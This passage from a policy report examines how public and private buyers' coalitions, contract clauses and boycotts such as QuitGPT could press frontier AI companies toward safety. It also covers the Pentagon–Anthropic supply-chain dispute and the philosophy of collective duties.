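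The first half of the claim, that a city buying alone has too little leverage, has better support. In *Cities Need a New Model for Incentivizing Responsible AI*, Royall (2025) describes leading a team in San Antonio that ran nearly 30 trials of new technology and then wrote responsible-AI requirements into the city's larger purchases. The team quickly found that it lacked the leverage to make those requirements work. San Antonio is one of the ten largest cities in the United States, so most of the coalition's members presumably have even less leverage.

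It is harder to show that acting together solved the problem. Hundreds of vendors have used the form, according to Kuehnert and colleagues, but many new AI firms were looking for government customers in the same years, and some would have filled in almost any form to get noticed. Nobody seems to have compared how often vendors answered before and after the coalition formed.

So far, the coalition's members have pooled their questions more than their spending. Royall wants cities to go further and use cooperative purchasing, in which one government runs a competition and others buy from the resulting contract. American governments already buy goods and services this way, from staplers to cloud services, through organisations such as NASPO ValuePoint and Sourcewell. In September 2025 the coalition's procurement committee was looking for kinds of AI that would suit a joint tender. Such a tender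 would give a vendor a stronger reason to accept a requirement, because meeting it could let the vendor sell to dozens of cities at once.

### What vendors wrote on the forms

Kuehnert and colleagues tested whether the forms help agencies vet AI. They interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies, for about 20 hours in total, and collected 39 forms that vendors had completed by October 2025. Two researchers separately scored each form on a three-point scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties group, then settled disagreements by discussion.

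Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 forms got top marks for this. 22 forms got the lowest mark on training data. One vendor said only that it had used "tens of thousands of images". Another ten named the type of data but rarely said how they had obtained it or which people it represented.

Test results were just as scarce. Twenty-one of the forms had none, and 18 of those mentioned a performance measure without giving a number. One vendor claimed 90% accuracy "based on internal testing", which means little to a city that doesn't know what the test contained. No vendor reported results on a public dataset, so agencies could not easily compare products.

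The interviews help explain why. Since the registry is searchable, vendors treat it partly as advertising, and one wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its form. Vendors also worried that competitors could use public-records laws to obtain anything they told a government. Some agency staff didn't want the detail anyway. For example, a city finance specialist cared about whether a product solved the problem, not how it worked.

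Other vendors could not answer fully because they had built their products on another company's model. A city that buys a chatbot built on GPT-4 sends the form to the chatbot's maker, which does not know what data OpenAI used. OpenAI knows but never receives the form. For a coalition concerned with frontier AI companies, this is a bigger problem than vague answers. Some interviewees suggested adding standard entries for the most common models. The coalition could also ask OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to complete one form for each model, and every vendor using that model could attach it to its own form.

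The study recommends that the coalition not certify products based on the forms alone. The coalition's reviewers mainly check that a form is complete, not that it is accurate. Agencies would do better to use a form to start a conversation, then follow up with a trial, an independent audit or a call to another city that has bought the product. This can work well where there is some trust. One privacy specialist described a vendor that gave honest but imperfect answers because it knew the agency was not trying to catch it out.

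The researchers scored how much vendors disclosed, not whether it was true, and did not compare them with vendors outside the coalition. Vendors willing to complete a voluntary form are probably more open than average, so typical vendors may disclose less. The researchers had volunteered in the coalition and worked with its leaders, which gave them some reason to judge the form favorably and makes their unflattering results more believable.

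### Model contract clauses in Europe

European agencies can use model contract clauses for AI published by the Public Buyers Community, a network that the European Commission supports. The clauses were developed from terms that Amsterdam wrote in 2018 for its own purchases of algorithms. The first version appeared in 2023, and an update in March 2025 aligned them with the EU's AI Act.

The longer version is for systems the act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants or helps decide who gets benefits. The supplier promises to manage the system's risks, check the quality of its data, keep technical records and logs, and make sure people can oversee it. The supplier must also help the agency explain the system's decisions, and the agency can audit whether the supplier has kept its promises. The shorter version covers less risky systems. Agencies have to settle matters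 such as price and liability elsewhere in the contract.

The clauses are voluntary, and an agency that uses them still signs its own contract and can offer a supplier only its own business. A central purchasing body, which negotiates contracts that many agencies can order from, could put the clauses into one of those contracts. A supplier that rejected them would then lose the chance to sell to any agency that ordered through that contract.

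Both the European clauses and GovAI's form were written to address harms such as biased decisions, inaccurate answers and misuse of residents' data, which are reasonable priorities for a city. But an AI company could meet all their requirements while protecting its model weights poorly or letting staff use an unexamined model internally. The European clauses cover the system an agency buys and leave the most dangerous risks of frontier models to the AI Act's separate duties for developers.

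### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Governments can also use their buying power to remove a supplier's restrictions. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company had loosened its terms for national security customers but still barred them from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts.

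The table draws on court records and on Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses |
| 26 February | Anthropic refused |
| 27 February | President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude in Pentagon systems a supply-chain risk |
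| 9 March | Anthropic sued in San Francisco and Washington |
| August | The San Francisco judge ruled against the government |
| 25 September | The Washington appeals court ruled for the government, 2–1 |
| 13 October | Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case |

A supply-chain-risk designation lets the government exclude a company because its products might expose the military to dangers such as spying or sabotage. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

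The government argues that the military cannot depend on a tool that might refuse a lawful task. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the court's majority found enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas had pointed out that AI models are unpredictable in any case (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). There is also a democratic argument that voters can remove a government that fights wars they oppose but have no such control over a software supplier.

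Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think the law treats a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin went further and concluded that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising it. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the record behind the government's actions as "slim". It also notes that the government had banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military.

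The two courts reached different results partly because the Pentagon had relied on two separate laws. Lin's ruling remained in effect after the appeals court's decision, but the Pentagon was already moving off Anthropic. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that the migration was nearly complete. The appeal was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

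The Pentagon's own spending gave it little leverage. Even if the $200 million had all been paid in one year, it would have been about 0.25% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in October 2026. The much larger threat was that other companies would have to stop using Claude. Anthropic told the court that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

Anthropic still refused the Pentagon's demand, and its revenue kept growing. Few private coalitions could threaten a loss that large, so an organiser should not assume that a supplier will accept a condition as soon as refusing costs more than accepting. A company may reject some conditions on principle, or because it thinks it would lose staff and other customers by giving in. Anthropic would probably find an outside examination much easier to accept than the Pentagon's demand, since it already allows some examinations.

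### The federal contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that agencies across the American government can order from, so one clause in those contracts can apply to many buyers. On 6 March 2026, three days after Hegseth's formal declaration, GSA published a draft clause for AI that would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use a supplier's AI system for "any lawful Government purpose". The clause would have barred the system from refusing requests because of the supplier's discretionary policies. It would also have required suppliers to make commercial efforts to follow "unbiased AI principles", under which models must be truthful and ideologically neutral.

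The argument for these terms resembles the Pentagon's. An agency that pays for a tool wants it to do lawful work, and officials should not get answers a supplier has slanted for political reasons. The draft also contained ordinary protections for government data, such as a ban on using it to train the supplier's models.

In comments to GSA, four civil-liberties groups (CDT, EFF, Protect Democracy Project and EPIC, 2026) welcomed some of the draft's privacy protections but opposed much of the rest. They argued that the ban on refusals would make AI less safe, because suppliers would have to let their systems answer regardless of the risk. The draft also said that suppliers need not retrain their models to comply, which left it unclear what they should do about a refusal that came from training. The groups objected that nobody can measure ideological neutrality, and that naming diversity, equity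 and inclusion as a dogma to avoid undermined the draft's claim to neutrality. Strict limits on human access to government data could also make it harder for a supplier to notice that its model was malfunctioning.

In June, GSA revised its proposed AI clause, dropping both the "any lawful purpose" licence and the ban on refusals (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). Under the new version, the government could use only the commercially available features that a contract called for. But the neutrality requirement became stricter. Suppliers now had to "ensure" that their models complied, and GSA could test the models without warning, using benchmarks it did not have to disclose in advance. In August, companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still had major objections (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause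 hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 with some of the changes industry groups had requested, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026). GSA issued it as a temporary departure from the normal purchasing rules, and formal rulemaking is still to come. Some earlier critics were relieved but still worried about how it would work in practice (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah'*).

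Unlike GovAI's form, the June version covered how developers train their models. It listed fine-tuning and the choice of training data among the ways a supplier might introduce an ideological slant. A government that can set conditions on training for neutrality could in principle do the same for safety. The June version's notice rules came closest to this. They required a supplier to give 30 days' warning before replacing or materially changing a model, and to report, within seven days of identifying it, any change that might raise safety concerns.

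### Testing as a condition of sale

The federal government may be able to address catastrophic risks in another way. A June 2026 executive order created a voluntary process in which developers give the government access to a new frontier model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Officials will use a classified benchmark to decide which models need special handling, mainly because of their cyberattack capabilities.

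Tillipman (2026) argues in *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* that federal purchasing could make this process compulsory without a new law. An agency could refuse to consider a model that has not been through it, or give higher marks to one that has. The second method is easier to introduce and may be just as effective at first. FedRAMP, the government's security review for cloud services, similarly began as guidance, soon became a practical requirement for selling to agencies, and later became law.

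This would be quite close to the condition the ten companies in the earlier example wanted, but buyers outside the government might learn very little from it. Tillipman recounts a June report in the *Wall Street Journal* that officials had told the government's civilian testing centre to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out the order. In early November, *The Information* reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the new process. A private coalition could not confidently rely on a test if both its standard and its results were secret.

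### What public buyers have and what they lack

A public agency can make a condition compulsory for every bidder, and in the United States it may be immune from antitrust law when it does so. In Europe, however, procurement law generally requires conditions to relate to what the agency is buying, not to the supplier's general corporate policy. A European city could probably demand test results for the model behind its chatbot, but it would have more trouble setting rules for models that the developer uses only internally.

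Public agencies also have lasting budgets. A city has to process building permits every year, even if a new chief executive has no interest in AI safety. But elections can change what an agency asks for. The federal neutrality requirement comes from a presidential order, and a later president could revoke it or replace it with a safety requirement.

Because governments usually publish their terms, other buyers can copy them. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends that private companies borrow the structure of the GSA clause, which gives the buyer notice of a model change, access to the new model, and a chance to test it. A private company may lack the bargaining power to get the same terms, but a supplier that already offers them to the government cannot easily claim that they are impossible.

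Local governments' main weakness as buyers is that they spend little on frontier models. Sharma and Adler note that American state and local governments spent about $1.3 trillion on purchases in 2019, more than twice the federal total, but almost none of it went to AI companies. If GovAI's 600 members each spent an average of $50,000 a year on Claude, they would spend $30 million together, less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue over the past twelve months. With a margin of 85% and a replacement rate of 0.5, losing all of them for a year would cost Anthropic about $13 million, less than half the cost of the $30 million examination.

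They are also short of people who can judge the answers they get. Tillipman notes that even federal purchasing teams generally lack the expertise and test facilities to assess a frontier model's cyber capabilities. In March 2026 GSA signed an agreement for the government's testing centre to support its shared AI platform, so that agencies would not each have to build their own. GovAI's 600 members could similarly share specialists. If each member contributed $5,000 a year, the total of $3 million could pay for perhaps a dozen people to check vendors' claims and run tests for every member.

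## Private buyers who have jointly asked for safety

Local governments spend too little on frontier models to put much pressure on the companies that make them. Large companies spend far more, and they have been jointly asking powerful suppliers in American health care for safety since 2000.

### The Leapfrog Group and hospital safety

American employers usually pay for their staff's health insurance, so they are indirectly some of the hospitals' biggest customers. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine estimated that medical errors killed about 98,000 people a year in the United States. The next year, more than 60 employers and other purchasers launched the Leapfrog Group and promised dramatic changes in how they bought care, according to Leapfrog Group's *Defining Moments From Our First 15 Years*. They wanted hospitals to adopt three practices, with deadlines that Relias Media's *Group to make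 business case for patient safety* lists:

- by the end of 2002, patients who need certain high-risk procedures should go to hospitals with good results or plenty of experience;
- by the end of 2003, doctors should enter prescriptions on a computer that can warn them of mistakes;
- by the end of 2003, specialists in critical care should staff intensive care units.

Leapfrog Group members agreed to reward good hospitals in at least two of three ways: sending them more patients, paying them more, or praising them publicly. But Managed Care's *Leapfrog Group Actions Will Be Felt Throughout the Health Care System* shows that helping employees make informed choices counted as sending more patients. A company could therefore keep its promise by praising a hospital and giving its own employees the hospital's safety results, without shifting any spending. It is unclear how much business members moved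 to good hospitals.

Leapfrog put more effort into publicity. It began surveying hospitals in 2001, and *Leapfrog Group has a new partner on road to safety* reports that 241 of the first 497 hospitals it contacted replied. Of the hospitals that replied, 53% met at least one of the standards, so only about a quarter of those contacted had shown that they met any. Leapfrog put results on a public website in 2002 and introduced letter grades in 2012, according to Leapfrog Group's *25 Years of Giant Leaps in Patient Safety*. It now grades nearly 3,000 hospitals from A to F and runs a separate programme that ties payments to survey results.

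In the early 2000s, Leapfrog's members insured 34 million people, or about 12% of Americans. But they often had much less influence on any one hospital than that share suggests, because hospitals serve local patients. Robert Margolis, who ran a large doctors' group in Los Angeles, told Medical Economics that Leapfrog companies employed only 5–10% of the Californians in managed-care plans. In Philadelphia the leading employers were the hospitals themselves. Margolis also said that doctors chose hospitals for their patients and paid little attention to what Leapfrog measured.

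Geography would be less of a problem for an AI coalition, because a developer sells much the same model everywhere, so members in Ohio and Osaka could press for the same changes. But software companies often choose the model inside a product for their customers, much as doctors choose the hospital for their patients.

Estimates of how many lives Leapfrog could save are much better known than any count of the lives it did save. Until 2003 it recommended that members contract for certain heart procedures only with hospitals that performed a minimum number of them, because hospitals with more practice tend to have fewer deaths. *Volume-based referral for cardiovascular procedures in the United States* cites separate estimates that such minimums could prevent 338 deaths a year in California and 1,871 nationwide. Both estimates assume that hospitals and patients follow the rule. *Has the leapfrog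 group had an impact on the health care market?* (Galvin, Delbanco and colleagues, 2005) credits the three practices with only a "theoretical capacity" to prevent thousands of deaths. Delbanco was Leapfrog's first chief executive.

A minimum number of operations is also a crude test, because it can send a patient from a small, excellent hospital to a large, mediocre one. In 2003 Leapfrog added death rates to its criteria, adjusted for how ill the patients were.

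Computerised prescribing eventually became common, but *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* attributes this partly to a federal law that gave hospitals incentives to adopt electronic records. In 2012 the Institute of Medicine found that the new systems had not yet improved medication safety as much as people expected. Leapfrog had introduced a tool for evaluating prescribing systems in 2008, presumably because having one did not guarantee that it caught mistakes.

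### What private buyers of AI have asked for

Companies have formed at least three coalitions that set common expectations for AI suppliers. The Data & Trusted AI Alliance, formerly the Data & Trust Alliance, is a nonprofit led by chief executives from many industries. The Fintech Open Source Foundation (FINOS, 2025) develops shared software and standards for banks. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) brings hospitals together with technology companies. A separate campaign, QuitGPT, urges individuals to stop using ChatGPT.

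| Effort | Whom it mainly protects | Sellers' place in its leadership | Duty to stop buying if a supplier refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data & Trusted AI Alliance | Companies that buy AI | IBM and Salesforce are members, and a former head of IBM is co-chair | None known |
| FINOS | Banks | Microsoft sits on the governing board | None known |
| CHAI | Hospitals and their patients | A Microsoft executive sat on the board until late 2025 | None known |
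| QuitGPT | The public | None known | Supporters pledge to leave, but nobody enforces it |

Two of the four are mainly about risks to the buyers themselves, such as data leaks, legal liability and unreliable products. CHAI covers both hospitals' own risks and patient safety, and only QuitGPT is mainly about risk to the wider public. As of 5 December 2026, no private coalition appears to make its purchases depend on how a frontier AI company develops, tests or secures its models, and no one has organised AI buyers to pay jointly for a public benefit, as Frontier's members do for carbon removal.

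### Questions for AI vendors

The Alliance's members include AT&T, General Motors, Johnson & Johnson, Mastercard, Nike and UPS. In October 2025 it published questions for companies to ask AI vendors before buying. The questions cover privacy, security, fairness, intellectual property and how well the vendor can explain its product, as well as commercial matters such as integration costs and the vendor's financial stability.

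A buyer starts with basic questions and asks for more detail only if the answers make it relevant. For example, it might ask whether a chatbot's maker keeps customers' conversations, and ask about storage and deletion only if the answer is yes. The Alliance supplies examples of strong answers so that a manager without technical training can recognise a weak one. A member that gets a weak answer can still buy the product.

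Vendors have welcomed the questions. The chief technology officer of Howso, an AI company, says a common set saves time by replacing scattered and repetitive ones. The GovAI Coalition's form offers the same benefit to companies that sell to cities. The time saved gives vendors a reason to answer the questions but not to change what they do.

An earlier project was a little more relevant to how developers build models. In July 2024, 19 of the Alliance's members, including Walmart, Pfizer and IBM, published standards for recording where data comes from, according to Cybersecurity Dive. If AI developers kept such records for training data, an evaluator could use them to look for dangerous material. But the members were addressing more ordinary problems, such as privacy and legal compliance.

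### Common controls for banks

Banks must show regulators that their technology is secure, and many of them rent it from the same few cloud companies. In June 2025 FINOS announced that Bank of America, BMO, Citi, Morgan Stanley and RBC were working on common controls for AI services, which are specific safeguards such as keeping a log of who used a model. FINOS also plans automated checks so that a bank can test whether a service has these safeguards without relying on the supplier's word.

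Microsoft, Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services are helping to write the controls that banks will apply to the providers' services, which gives the providers a chance to keep the controls easy to meet. The banks have kept a strong position in the underlying cloud security project, which announced a steering committee in April 2026 with representatives from Citi, LSEG, Morgan Stanley, RBC and BlackRock. Moffat (2026) writes in *Common Cloud Controls (CCC)* that the committee gives the industry a "collective voice" to cloud providers. FINOS also set up an AI Fund in June and reports that its founding members are DTCC, Morgan Stanley, NatWest and RBC.

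These buyers have money, engineers and a regular way of working together, which most of the GovAI Coalition's members lack. But an automated check of a cloud service cannot show how OpenAI trained the model that runs on it. The banks also compete with one another, so they would face a greater legal risk if they agreed to boycott services that failed the checks.

### The Coalition for Health AI

CHAI had more than 1,300 member organisations when it announced its first board in March 2024 (CHAI, 2024). CHAI's *Who we are* now puts the number at nearly 3,000. Only 218 are health systems, which run hospitals and clinics, and about three-quarters come from industry.

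CHAI's most ambitious plan was a national network of about 30 laboratories that would test AI tools before hospitals bought them. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* reports that in October 2024, about 80 people from member organisations were still asking who would pay for the tests and how the laboratories would disclose conflicts of interest. CHAI dropped the plan in early 2025. Its chief executive, Brian Anderson, says hospitals turned out to be more interested in monitoring the tools they already used. One large health system was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models.

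A small part of the idea survives. Two medical schools have supplied patient records, with identifying details removed, to the company BeeKeeper AI, which can run different vendors' heart-failure models on the same records in a secure system. This makes the results easier to compare than those from vendors' own tests.

CHAI also publishes a model card on which developers describe a tool's intended patients, performance, security and known risks. *The organization rolling out AI 'nutrition labels' for healthcare*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that CHAI designed the card partly for hospitals to use when buying. However, CHAI tells vendors to share as much as they can without compromising their intellectual property, which gives them an easy excuse to leave out awkward information.

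Some start-ups share revenue with CHAI instead of paying a membership fee, according to one of them. This could give CHAI an interest in the success of companies whose products it is meant to help hospitals judge.

In October 2025 two senior federal health officials accused CHAI of trying to act as a regulator, and their boss, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., called it a "cartel". Microsoft and Amazon then left. Anderson says no hospitals or other care providers left. Large sellers have business with the government in many other areas, so they may be the first members to leave a coalition that officials dislike.

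### The campaign to leave ChatGPT

QuitGPT began in early 2026, after public records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to a group supporting President Trump. It grew quickly at the end of February, when OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon just after Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms.

The organisers set out their demands in *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview with a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers. They want OpenAI's executives to stop donating to Trump and to the technology industry's super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections. They also want OpenAI to refuse to let anyone use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. They say they will end the boycott only when someone has verified that OpenAI has met these demands. None of the demands concerns how OpenAI trains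 or tests its models.

The number of people who have joined is unclear. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* reported more than 17,000 pledges early in the campaign. The organisers later claimed 4.5 million supporters, but Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* explains that the campaign's website bases its total partly on social media shares and app data, so the count may include people who never paid for ChatGPT.

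The organisers estimate that they directly caused more than 200,000 cancellations. If each subscriber paid $20 a month, OpenAI lost about $48 million a year, or roughly 0.1% of its current annualised revenue. Even 4.5 million cancellations at that price would cost it less than 3% of that revenue. The organisers also claim to have cut OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion, but the company is not listed, so nobody can check this against a share price.

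App data show that some people reacted at once. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reports that American uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% on 28 February. Few people delete an app on an ordinary day, so a rise that large can still involve a small share of users. Daily American users of the app fell by 13% that Saturday and another 5% on Sunday, but were only about 2% lower than in the previous week. Website visits fell further, to 17% below the previous week's level on Sunday. On Monday, Americans downloaded Claude more often than ChatGPT for the first time.

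The fall did not last, or other growth soon hid it. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February and more than 1.2 billion by early December, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. ChatGPT might have grown faster without the boycott, but OpenAI had no lasting shortage of customers.

OpenAI changed the Pentagon contract within days. Nolan (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*, reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". The new terms bar intentional use of OpenAI's systems for domestic surveillance of Americans and restrict the use of data bought from commercial sources, such as phone location records. Military intelligence agencies would need a separate change to the contract to use the service. But a lawyer who welcomed the surveillance terms pointed out that they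 did not cover autonomous weapons.

The boycott may have helped to win these concessions, but many OpenAI employees had also signed a letter supporting Anthropic, and some researchers criticised the deal in public. Losing a few skilled researchers could worry an AI company more than losing 200,000 subscribers. Because both kinds of pressure came in the same weekend, nobody can tell how much each contributed.

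The campaign had less success with political donations, which Brockman made with his own money rather than OpenAI's. According to QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future*, the organisers have since gathered more than 50 groups to ask politicians to reject money from Leading the Future, a super PAC that Brockman helped found.

Individuals can switch chatbots in a few minutes, and QuitGPT recommended alternatives including Claude and Gemini (Euronews, 2026). Institutions move more slowly but spend much more. One supporter at the University of Edinburgh collected 500 signatures asking it to cancel an OpenAI contract worth over $1 million a year. Cancelling it would cost OpenAI as much as losing more than 4,000 subscribers who each paid $20 a month.

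In September 2026 the scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus called for a boycott over catastrophic risks. Marcus (2026), in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, wants AI companies to stop building, or at least deploying, systems that people cannot trust, and would lift the boycott once they "get their house in order". This is much closer to a safety condition than QuitGPT's demands, but it is one writer's proposal, and no group of buyers has backed it. Marcus also names no test that a company could pass, so a company that wanted to comply would not know when it had done enough.

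## Whether buyers ought to join and by what right they set terms

Since no coalition of private buyers yet attaches safety conditions to frontier AI, a company that wanted to join one would have to help create it. Philosophers writing about climate change, poverty and sweatshops have argued that people in this position sometimes have a moral duty to do so. Applied to AI, the argument has four steps:

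- A company that buys frontier AI contributes to a serious risk to other people.
- It cannot reduce that risk alone.
- A group of buyers could reduce it.
- Each buyer should therefore take reasonable steps towards forming the group.

### Whether buyers contribute to the risk

An average large customer supplies about 0.006% of Anthropic's revenue. Lawford-Smith's *Unethical Consumption & Obligations to Signal* discusses the philosopher Shelly Kagan's argument that even small purchases can matter. Suppose a shop orders another 100 sweatshop T-shirts each time it sells 100. A shopper who doesn't know the running total has a 1% chance of triggering an order for 100 shirts, which averages out at one shirt per purchase. A customer's payments could likewise trigger an AI company's decision to train a larger model. But if waiting customers would replace 90% of that spending, the company gains only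 a tenth of what the customer pays.

Lawford-Smith doubts that a single purchase makes enough difference to create a duty to boycott, and bases the duty to organise on people's ability to help. Elizabeth Kahn, in *Injustice and collectivization in world politics*, links the duty to harm, proposing that people who are likely to contribute to structural injustice in future have a duty now to prevent it. A duty based on ability is easier to defend for AI, because nobody has to prove that a particular purchase made anyone less safe. It could also apply to organisations that buy no AI, but customers can do more because they have spending to withhold.

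Only Anthropic's largest customers are big enough to change its behaviour alone. The top five spent an average of about $1.7 billion each in the first nine months of 2026. Losing one of them would cost Anthropic about $140 million in profit over nine months, even if it replaced 90% of that customer's spending. That is far more than the $30 million cost of the examination. A customer that large should ask for the examination now, without waiting for a coalition.

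A few hundred average large customers could together match the cost of the examination but not the cost of a long delay, so the argument for a duty to join is much stronger for some conditions than for others.

### Whether an unorganised group can have a duty

In 1970 the philosopher Virginia Held imagined seven strangers in a subway car. One beats and strangles another to death over five minutes while the other five watch. None of the five could have stopped the attacker alone, but any two almost certainly could have, without serious injury. Held concluded that the five were responsible as a group.

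Schwenkenbecher (2013), in *Joint Duties and Global Moral Obligations*, agrees that the five strangers did wrong but denies that the group had a duty, because only an agent can have a duty and five strangers with no way of making decisions together are not an agent. None of them had a duty to stop the attack alone either, since none of them could. Schwenkenbecher argues that the five held the duty jointly, much as two people can perform a dance that neither could perform alone. Each is therefore to blame for failing to join in.

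Joint duties depend on the ability to act together. People need a common goal, and each has to believe that the others will contribute. Schwenkenbecher thinks passers-by at a car accident can meet these requirements but the world's population cannot. AI buyers fall in between. Anthropic's 11,900 large customers are scattered and mostly don't know who the others are, but they have staff, lawyers and trade associations.

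Buyers also disagree about what to do. Schmid, another philosopher who discusses Held's case, argues that strangers share responsibility only if they have the right sort of knowledge of what they should be doing together. On the train, everyone can see that somebody must restrain the attacker, but some buyers might reasonably prefer an examination, and others better security or a delay.

Lawford-Smith (2015) argues in *What 'We'?* that unorganised groups have no obligations. Suppose three friends find a broken-down car that will move only if all three push. Two of them dislike the driver and refuse to help. It would be good if all three pushed, but the third has no duty to push alone, since the car would not move. Similarly, a statement that "AI buyers" must make AI safer does not assign a task to any particular buyer.

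Collins (2013), in *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties*, proposes a solution that Lawford-Smith develops. Each individual has a duty to take steps towards forming an organised group, and the group has a duty to act once it exists. Lawford-Smith requires only that somebody propose goals and a way of assigning tasks, that at least two people take these seriously in their own decisions, and that somebody assign the tasks. Ten companies with written rules and a monitor would easily qualify.

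If nobody forms a coalition and criminals use a stolen model to shut down a hospital, Lawford-Smith could say only that each buyer had failed to help organise, not that buyers had together failed to prevent the shutdown. Lawford-Smith admits that this is unsatisfying. But for a purchasing manager, Collins's version is more useful than a duty shared with thousands of strangers, because the manager can start on it alone.

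### Poor odds and unfair shares

The coalition may well fail even if every buyer does its part. Lawford-Smith accepts that willing people may never agree on a leader or a plan, but replies that the early steps require little of them.

Suppose a successful coalition would prevent an expected $100 million of harm. A company that spends $20,000 of staff time helping to organise it does something worthwhile if this raises the chance of success by more than one in 5,000. Full membership, which costs $500,000 in the ten-company example, would have to raise that chance by more than one in 200. Joining would easily do so if eight members are needed and the company would be the eighth, but it could not if only three others will ever sign. These figures treat a dollar of the company's money as equal to a dollar of harm to somebody else. A company that thinks it should spend more than a dollar to prevent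 a dollar of harm to strangers would act for a smaller increase in the chance of success.

Even if it seems unfair to carry a burden that others refuse, their refusal removes the duty only if it makes success impossible or the remaining burden too heavy. In Held's case, two bystanders would still have to act if the other three stayed in their seats, even though the two would bear all the risk. The bystanders risked little, but a small bank that could lose its best clients to a rival with a newer model risks much more, so it could reasonably insist that its main competitors sign too.

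### How much of the duty a conditional pledge satisfies

Lawford-Smith sees the statement "I will if sufficiently many others will" as a first step towards forming a group. The speaker has to do little unless others join, and the statement gives others less reason to think that nobody else is willing. But people may not believe a promise that someone can make without giving anything up. Lawford-Smith imagines meeting someone in a T-shirt that promises to offset all her emissions if others do the same. The promise is less impressive once you find activists around the corner giving the shirts away.

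Signals that involve little sacrifice are enough if a capable organisation already exists and only needs supporters. Where no such organisation exists, as with AI safety conditions, Lawford-Smith thinks the signal should involve some sacrifice.

A company could also make its pledge depend on a condition it expects won't be met. If the pledge binds only when 900 of Anthropic's 1,000 largest customers sign, the company has promised almost nothing. A pledge satisfies much more of the duty if its threshold is within reach and the company backs the pledge with a deposit. The company should probably also ask a few other buyers to sign, and it must keep its word if enough buyers sign. If it does its part and too few sign, it has done most of what anyone could reasonably ask.

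Lawford-Smith accepts that people need not signal when the drawbacks far outweigh the benefits. For an American company, the antitrust risk of a public pledge may be that serious, in which case the company could help pay for a shared evaluation instead.

### Whether customers need a mandate

Even if companies have a duty to reduce a risk, nobody elected them to decide how. The philosopher Waheed Hussain raised this worry in a 2012 article about consumers who use their spending to change society. Fink and Schubert set out and criticise his argument in *The Morality of Price/Quality and Ethical Consumerism*.

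Hussain gives the example of a rich person who bribes officials to spend more on health care for the poor. The result may be good, but the bribery denies other citizens their say. Consumers who use their bargaining power to change how others behave are doing something like making law, so Hussain thinks they should meet standards similar to those for lawmaking. The table applies Hussain's six conditions to the ten companies that want an independent examination.

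| Hussain's condition | Whether the ten companies meet it |
|---|---|
| Nobody loses a basic liberty | Yes |
| The aim fits a reasonable idea of the common good | Yes, if the aim is to protect outsiders |
| Lawmakers have not already addressed the issue | Unclear, because California and the European Union have partly done so |
| The group decides in a representative and deliberative way | No, because the companies represent only themselves |
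| The group produces standards and arguments that could support a future law | Yes, if it publishes them |
| The group raises awareness and, if necessary, seeks legislation | Only if the companies also campaign |

Hussain exempts people who shop purely on price and quality. Markets need such shoppers to produce exchanges that make some people better off and nobody worse off.

Fink and Schubert object that a consumer who broke Hussain's rules could escape them by becoming purely selfish. As Hussain accepts, ordinary shopping also changes society enormously. It can cause harms, such as global warming, that ethical buyers try to reduce. A bank that buys the cheapest AI model without asking about safety also influences how the technology develops without a public vote.

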